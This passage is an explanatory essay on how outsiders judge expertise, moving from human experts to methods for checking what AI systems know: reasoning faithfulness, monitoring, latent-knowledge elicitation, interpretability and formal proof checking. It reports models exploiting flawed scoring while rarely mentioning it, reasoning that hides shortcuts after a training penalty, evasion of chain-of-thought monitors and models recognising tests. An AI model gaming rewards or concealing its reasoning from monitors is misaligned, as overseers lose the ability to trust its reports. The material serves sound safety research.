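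The views differ on cases that are new to the expert. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports was unexpectedly damaged. The firefighters had no opportunity to learn how such a building behaves, so by the second condition we should not trust their intuition. But a firefighter with a good internal model of how hot steel weakens might have judged the danger correctly. The conditions are therefore a cautious test that can reject sound judgements as well as unsound ones.

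They can also be hard to apply, because an outsider may not know how regular an environment is. If it is only weakly regular, a statistical formula will often do better than the expert, mainly because it is consistent.

### The same case twice

Some judgements have no right answer to compare them with, or the answer arrives years later. In 2003, David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a test for such cases. They argued that a good judge must respond differently to different cases and similarly to the same case on different occasions. The test presents several cases at least twice each and divides the first quality by the lack of the second:

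ratio = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Discrimination is the variance of the judge's average ratings for the different cases, multiplied by the number of times each case appears. Inconsistency is the variance among ratings of the same case, averaged over cases.

Suppose three inspectors each rate three pipe joints twice, from 0 (sound) to 10 (about to fail). Joint 1 is sound, joint 2 is worn and joint 3 is about to fail, but the person running the test doesn't know this.

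| Inspector | Joint 1 | Joint 2 | Joint 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 3 | 4, 6 | 7, 9 | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Ben | 2, 6 | 3, 7 | 4, 8 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Cal | 7, 9 | 4, 6 | 1, 3 | 18 | 2 | 9 |

Ana's average ratings of the three joints are 2, 5 and 8, which have a variance of 9. She rated each joint twice, so her discrimination is 2 × 9 = 18. Her two ratings of each joint have a variance of 2, so her ratio is 18 / 2 = 9. Ben's ratings of the same joint differ more than his average ratings of different joints. His ratio is 0.25, so the plant could safely disregard his ratings.

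But Cal gets the joints exactly the wrong way round and still scores as well as Ana. Weiss and Shanteau accepted that a high ratio is necessary for good judgement but not sufficient, because a person can be consistently wrong. An astrologer who always reads the same chart the same way would also score well.

Researchers have compared the ratio with accuracy on tasks with known right answers. Twelve experienced golfers putted towards targets at three distances, and the researchers calculated each golfer's ratio using only how far the balls rolled. The golfers' ranking by this ratio correlated at 0.68 with their ranking by accuracy. For 20 students doing difficult mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46. Comparing each golfer's putts with the group's average gave a higher correlation with accuracy, 0.89, but agreement with the group is a poor guide when most of the group is wrong.

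The ratio did less well with flying. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The three groups' ratios did not differ significantly and were unrelated to flight experience. We can't tell from the ratio alone whether it missed the pilots' skill or whether they had learned little about this particular judgement from flying.

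A consistency test works for experts who recognise patterns, weigh cues or use a model, but it can be unfair to someone who is tracking. If Operator B's gauge reads 104 litres after a slow fall on Monday and again after a fast fall on Thursday, B should estimate a bigger leak on Thursday. A tester who repeated only the reading would count the difference as inconsistency. The tester has to repeat the history as well as the reading, and disguise the case well enough that the expert doesn't just remember the first answer.

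### Questions for a mechanic

An outsider can check whether an expert has an internal model by asking about the quantities that lead to the conclusion, what would happen if something changed, and what would surprise the expert. Suppose a car overheats in slow traffic but not on the motorway, and a mechanic says the cooling fan has failed. Coolant carries heat from the engine to the radiator, where passing air removes it. The car's movement supplies that air on the motorway, but the fan has to supply it in slow traffic.

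| The owner's question | A good answer | Could a mechanic who only matches patterns give it? |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong? | The fan has failed. | Yes. Overheating only in traffic is a familiar sign. |
| What would surprise you? | Overheating on the motorway as well. | Yes. It would break the familiar pattern. |
| Would it help to turn on the heater? | Yes, because the heater takes heat out of the coolant. | Yes. Many drivers know this trick. |
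| When the engine has overheated at a standstill, how warm is the hose that leaves the radiator? | Nearly as hot as the one that enters it, because hardly any air is passing through. | Only after measuring it on similar cars. |
| What if the car stood with its engine running and its nose to a strong wind? | It would overheat more slowly, or not at all. | Probably not, unless such a case had come up before. |

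The first three answers therefore reveal very little about how the mechanic thinks. The fourth is more useful, and an owner who knows nothing about cars can check it by writing it down and then watching the mechanic point an infrared thermometer at both hoses. The wind question is even less familiar, but anyone who has just read how a radiator works could answer it, so a correct answer is evidence of only a small model. "How many minutes longer would it take?" is a better question, because someone with a rough idea of how things work can often predict the direction of an effect but not its size. The language models that answered questions about Freeciv had the same weakness.

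The owner should ask for the diagnosis before asking detailed questions. Larrick and Feiler describe a 2004 experiment in which Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman showed doctors photographs of skin diseases. Some doctors first read a list of every feature visible in the photograph. The list made trainees more accurate, but it made family doctors and dermatologists less accurate, apparently because it drew their attention to features they had learned to ignore. Detailed questions before a diagnosis could make an expert less accurate in the same way.

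A mechanic who can't answer the harder questions may still be the right person to replace the fan. Someone who has repaired hundreds of fans, and found out the same afternoon whether each repair worked, meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The missing answers matter more if the car has an unusual cooling system, or if the new fan doesn't solve the problem. Good answers are also limited evidence, because a mechanic might work them out on the spot without having used them in the diagnosis. People also often think they can explain a device, then find they can't when they try.

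Recognition alone can tell an expert what would surprise them, but asking the question can also help show whether they notice when a case is unfamiliar. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice that a case fits no familiar category as a mark of real expertise, and they mention physicians who then search deliberately for the diagnosis. They also observe that weather forecasters and engineers typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence. An outsider can test for this ability by slipping in a case that the expert has no good way to judge. If the expert answers it as readily as the other cases, the outsider has a reason to doubt those answers too.

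### Foxes and hedgehogs

Political commentators usually have answers to "what if" questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The forecasters gave probabilities for possible outcomes, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. According to Kahneman and Klein, their long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

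Tetlock also compared two types of expert, using terms from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explained most events by one big idea, while "foxes" drew on many ideas and tolerated contradictions between them. The foxes' forecasts were more accurate. The hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-term forecasts about their own specialities, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to defend their big idea.

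Hedgehogs also tend to make bolder forecasts, which could explain some of the difference. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose an event happens half the time, and neither of two forecasters can predict when. One who always says either 90% or 10% will average 0.41, while one who always says either 60% or 40% will average 0.26, just because their forecasts are less bold. However, Tetlock found that foxes were also better at giving higher probabilities to events that happened.

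This makes Kahneman and Klein's explanation of the experts' failure look too strong. They say that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible" because history is too complex. If some experts can tell more likely events from less likely ones, political events must be at least slightly regular.

A hedgehog may well have a coherent internal model. With a single idea about what drives history, the hedgehog can say what caused the last crisis, what will cause the next one and what would have happened under another president, and all the answers will agree. Larrick and Feiler point out that an astrologer can also reason coherently and eloquently without making accurate predictions. The questions to the mechanic were worth asking because someone could check the answers by measuring the hoses. A political expert's coherent story can't replace that kind of check, so an outsider has to ask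 for probabilities and dates, write them down, and score enough of them that luck evens out.

### Papers that their authors may not understand

Universities now have to check whether researchers understand their own work. Until recently, anyone who published a proof of a difficult theorem almost certainly understood it, so an outsider could treat the paper as evidence of that understanding. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, repeats the joke that "Deans can't read but they can count." AI has weakened the link between publishing a proof and understanding it, so counting papers is now less informative.

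The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 in response to AI tools. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, these tools make it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The programme committee fears that authors will give talks and be unable to answer basic questions. It also feared a surge in submissions. It expected 1,200 to 1,600, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years, and STOC received 1,665.

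Each author may now submit at most five papers to STOC, and every author must be human. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors must also send a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them appears on screen and explains the work. STOC began asking for recorded talks in 2020 because of COVID (Huiberts, 2026, *The STOC Video*), but it now wants evidence that the authors understand the paper. Its *Author Video Instructions* therefore asks for the main ideas behind the proofs, the technical difficulties and how the authors overcame them. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

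The video will probably catch authors who have made no effort to understand their paper. It tests other authors less well, because they can rehearse a clear explanation written by someone else or by an AI system, and viewers can't interrupt to ask what would happen if one of the theorem's conditions changed.

A group of theory faculty, quoted by Fortnow, recommends that departments consider at most three of a job candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones, and test more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands them. The group suggests a "chalk talk" at the blackboard or interviews with more mathematics in them, where the questioners can depart from the script.

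Fortnow doubts some of the alternatives. Once departments judge candidates by their statements about how they used AI, candidates will word these carefully and perhaps misleadingly. Recommendation letters have always needed interpretation, and many now seem to be AI-generated. An AI interviewer could test how well candidates know their own research, but Fortnow suspects that departments would be uneasy about letting an AI do this.

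A computer can check a proof, so nobody has to test the author to trust the theorem. Departments and conferences also want to know things such as whether the person can teach the result, answer questions about it and choose a sensible next problem. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October 2026 made a similar distinction. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that a paper's authors collectively understand it "at a granular level" unless the paper specifies who did what, and states that neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this responsibility. It also suggests that job applications might include explanatory videos.

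Blackboard questions normally need a questioner who can follow the mathematics, so the dean has to rely on colleagues. If the proof is machine-checked, the dean can check the answer to at least one kind of question without understanding the mathematics. The dean could ask the candidate which step would fail first if the theorem lost one of its conditions, write down the answer, then have someone delete the condition and run the checker. The first line the checker rejects shows where the proof depends on the condition, although the theorem might still be provable without it. The dean can then compare that line with the candidate's answer.

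## How to check what an AI system knows

In some ways, an AI system is easier to question than a job candidate at a blackboard. Many systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can ask a system the same question hundreds of times without it remembering earlier attempts. They can also record its internal activity. But written reasoning helps an outsider only if it includes what guided the answer, and internal activity helps only if the system stores its knowledge in a form that someone can find and interpret. Checking the answer itself requires neither assumption and works whether or not the system has an internal model, but for many answers there is no good check.

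### What written reasoning leaves out

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave AI models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers could test the same model with and without the hint, whereas Nisbett and Wilson had to compare different groups of people to measure the effect of a detail.

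Researchers trained models on questions where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six versions of the experiment, their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

A model can copy an answer from a hint without working anything out, so it can easily leave the hint out of its written reasoning. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that reasoning the model needs is harder to leave out. For example, a hint might give the answer only as the remainder after dividing a long product by 4. A model that can't do this calculation internally has to write it out, where a reader can see it. When Emmons and colleagues made tasks hard enough to require written reasoning, models struggled to hide what they were doing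 unless they had detailed instructions for hiding it or had been trained against the monitor.

This protection weakens as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

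When a model needs its written working, the text is part of how it reaches the answer. Suppose an AI system controlling the leaking tank writes "the leak is about 3 litres a minute" before it sets the reserve valve. The text then contains an estimate of the hidden leak rate, even if the network itself holds none. To test whether the system uses that estimate, a researcher can change the 3 to a 5 and let the system continue. If the valve setting stays the same, the system probably wasn't using the estimate.

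### An accidental penalty

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to score well without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but does nothing else.

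*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's safety document. The training run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning. But features that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

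Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, it took 126 at the end, 46 of them silently. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number of silent shortcuts would have quadrupled. Someone who counted the terms would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them, and writing less doesn't necessarily lower its score on the task. The penalty probably caused the fall in mentions of shortcuts, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning. Dragan and Popa give the penalised run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

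The reasoning was still worth reading, because almost two-thirds of the shortcuts appeared in it even at the end of training. But when no shortcut appeared, that was now much weaker evidence that the model had done the task properly.

### Two reporters that fit the same cases

Researchers who read a network's internal activity don't depend on what the system chooses to write, but they have to translate the activity. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, set out why this is hard. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, uses the example of a vault that holds a diamond:

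1. Researchers train a network, the predictor, to predict what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions.
2. A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may work out that the diamond is gone, although it correctly predicts that the camera will still show one.
3. The researchers train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"
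4. They train the reporter on cases in which people can tell what the right answer is.
5. They then rely on the reporter in cases where people can't tell.

The reporter might learn to translate what the predictor knows, or to work out what a person would conclude from the footage.

| What happens | What the camera shows | A reporter that translates | A reporter that imitates a person |
|---|---|---|---|
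| Nobody enters | The diamond | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty stand | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture | What looks like the diamond | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

Both reporters answer correctly in the first two cases, which are the only ones that people can label reliably from the footage. More training on such cases therefore can't favour one reporter over the other. If the training data included a case like the third, people would probably label it wrongly and so train the reporter to imitate them.

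Christiano and colleagues looked for training methods that would favour translation. One idea was to penalise slow reporters, because a translator might only have to look up something the predictor has already worked out, while an imitator has to go through a person's reasoning. But the predictor's model of the vault could be so unlike a person's that translating it takes longer than imitating the person. They wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal that could plausibly fail.

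Easier cases may not need such a guarantee. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They could often still recover the correct answer from a model's internal activity using a probe. True statements were harder to tell from false ones in untruthful contexts than in truthful ones, and the best method closed 89% of that gap, or 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. But the researchers already knew every answer and had taught the models to make the errors, while in the vault nobody knows the answer in the cases that matter.

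### When there is no single model to report

The vault example assumes that the predictor has something like a picture of the vault. It might instead have many separate rules, like the "bag of heuristics" that language models use for short sums. One rule might predict that the image will stay the same if it has been still for an hour, and another that it will darken when the door closes. Together, these rules could predict the footage after a theft even if nothing in the network represented "the diamond is gone". There would be nothing for a reporter to translate, though a reporter that imitates a person would work as well as before.

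The rules might also carry conflicting information. If activity linked to the door suggests a theft and activity linked to the image suggests that all is well, the reporter needs a way to weigh the two. People would have to train it to do so using cases they can check, which brings back the original difficulty. The reporter would also be making its own judgement instead of passing on what the predictor knows.

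If no part of the system represents that the diamond is gone, the system isn't hiding that fact from the vault's owner. But it could still be dangerous. A system that controls the vault might have learned that covering the camera earns a good score, without representing the loss of the diamond.

The Alignment Research Center later proposed looking for predictions that a system reaches in an unusual way. Normally, the system predicts that the diamond will be visible because the diamond is on its stand. If the same prediction starts to depend on different parts of the network, the owner should investigate, even if nobody can interpret what those parts do. This approach doesn't require the system to have a single model of the vault, but a harmless change, such as a new light bulb, might also lead to an unnecessary investigation.

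### Turning internal activity into text

Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, has shifted from trying to explain networks fully to safety work that should produce benefits within 18 months. Explaining all of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but turning its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic now runs monitors built on these text tools in production, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

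Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such tool. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One turns a piece of the model's internal activity into a few paragraphs of English, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding:

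score = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activity)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activity, and 1 is perfect. The pairs in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the text left out 20% to 40% of the variation.

Nobody has to label the descriptions as true or false, which avoids one part of the reporter problem. But the score doesn't measure whether they are true. Before the main training, the researchers trained both copies on summaries of the text the model had been reading, which gave the descriptions a readable style. A description that mostly restated this text could score well, because the second copy could use it to recreate some of the same activity. An outsider might then mistake what the model had read for what it had concluded.

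The descriptions also contain invented details. Given a passage about a dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. An outsider can therefore use the tool to find leads but should confirm them in another way. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English question in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

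The researchers also tested whether the model uses what the text describes. They asked Opus 4.6 to finish a rhyming couplet about someone grabbing a carrot. By the end of the first line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" and related words in the description to make it about a mouse, then used the second copy to turn the edit into a change in the model's activity. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

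Developers particularly want to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the tool found signs of this on 26% of problems in a coding test, SWE-bench Verified, but in under 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check these figures against the model's actual beliefs, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test questions to make them more realistic. The signs became less common, as they should if the tool detects whether the model recognises a test.

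### Reading single neurons

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful about understanding networks directly. Researchers had long thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same artificial neuron to save space. Their most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

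In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate directions. In the open language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these directions seem to have one main job, and another 7% seem to have two related jobs. Cammarata doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Many neurons that appear to mix jobs started with one that broadened during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on which responses researchers ignore as too weak and on what they count as one job.

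Other researchers have found some support for this view. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons are units of computation, and that people can describe them briefly and predict their activity. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

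Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seem to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Someone who only asked the models questions might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks Cammarata's essay gives an unrealistic picture, and estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Understanding each neuron is also different from understanding how a model uses thousands of them together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost as good. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest.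 But the largest model has so many more neurons in total that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

*Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026) makes a more basic objection, that interpretability researchers mistake abstractions and statistical artefacts for real things inside a network. A label such as "Colorado neuron" may indeed only summarise the passages that most activate the neuron. Changing the neuron's activity partly answers the objection, because it tests what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap found that steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.

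Labelling every neuron perfectly wouldn't show whether a network has an internal model. For example, the neurons that language models use for short sums are fairly easy to describe, but together they form a collection of shortcuts.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Researchers can also try to teach a system's knowledge to people without putting it into words. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from its neural network and taught them to four grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

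The researchers compared the lines of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for patterns of internal activity that separated the two. Each pattern was a possible concept. They kept those that matched AlphaZero's games better than human games, which suggested that people might not know them yet. They also tested whether each concept could be taught. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on a few example positions, and kept the concept if that version then chose better moves in other positions that involved it.

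The four grandmasters first tried to find the best move in a set of positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

Each set contained only a dozen or so positions, so the smallest gain could be a single extra correct answer. The experiment also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so the grandmasters may have improved partly by getting used to the kind of position. Still, it tested an extracted concept more strictly than checking whether a description of it sounds plausible, because the grandmasters had to use the concept in positions they had not seen before.

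The method needs only a pattern that separates good lines from worse ones, so it doesn't assume that AlphaZero has a single model that someone could read out. The grandmasters may have learned to recognise a new type of position without learning how AlphaZero judges it.

### Checking only the answer

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI system, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, so someone who read a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 16 years to finish it.

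The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones, so nobody has to read all of it to know that it is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. People checking any Lean proof still have to confirm that the final line states the theorem as mathematicians understand it and that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions, but this is far less work than reading the whole proof. They don't need to know whether the AI system has an internal model of the mathematics, recognises patterns from other proofs or tries millions of steps until some work.

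The check establishes that the theorem is true, but it doesn't help anyone understand why. A 76,000-line version followed five days later, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that computer checks confirmed it too. At the same pace, someone could read this version in less than a month. But a mathematician who had confirmed every line might still be unable to explain the main idea or tell whether it would help with another problem. The grandmasters, by contrast, learned something from AlphaZero that they could use, though they had no proof that it was right.

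Few judgements allow a check as complete as this one.

| Judgement | Possible check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This proof is valid | A computer checks every step | Whether the formal statement has the intended meaning |
| These two primes multiply to give this number | Multiply them and test that each is prime | Nothing of importance |
| This program works | Run it on test cases | What it does with other inputs |
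| There is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow | Score many such forecasts | Whether the forecasts will stay accurate in unusual weather |
| This patient is bleeding internally | Scan the patient | Patients who can't wait for a scan |
| This patient would have done worse on the other drug | None for a single patient | What would have happened |
| This law will reduce poverty in 20 years | None before the decision | Almost everything |

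Complete checks are possible when someone can state exactly what counts as a right answer and can test an answer more easily than find one. Even then, a written specification can leave out something important. A computer could verify that the tank system will never let the tank overflow, even if the system does this by never letting any water in. Tests of programs are even easier to pass without doing what was intended, as happened with the shortcuts in Google's training run.

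When answers can be checked but checking them all would take too much work, an outsider can check a random sample. If 300 randomly chosen answers contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would pass this check only about 5% of the time. This calculation assumes the system behaves the same way when nobody is checking. Since models often seem to detect coding tests, it is safer to sample answers from ordinary use and check them afterwards.

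The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. An AI system's correct answers to 300 questions about ordinary days at the tank are little evidence of how it will do on the day someone first shuts off the draw.
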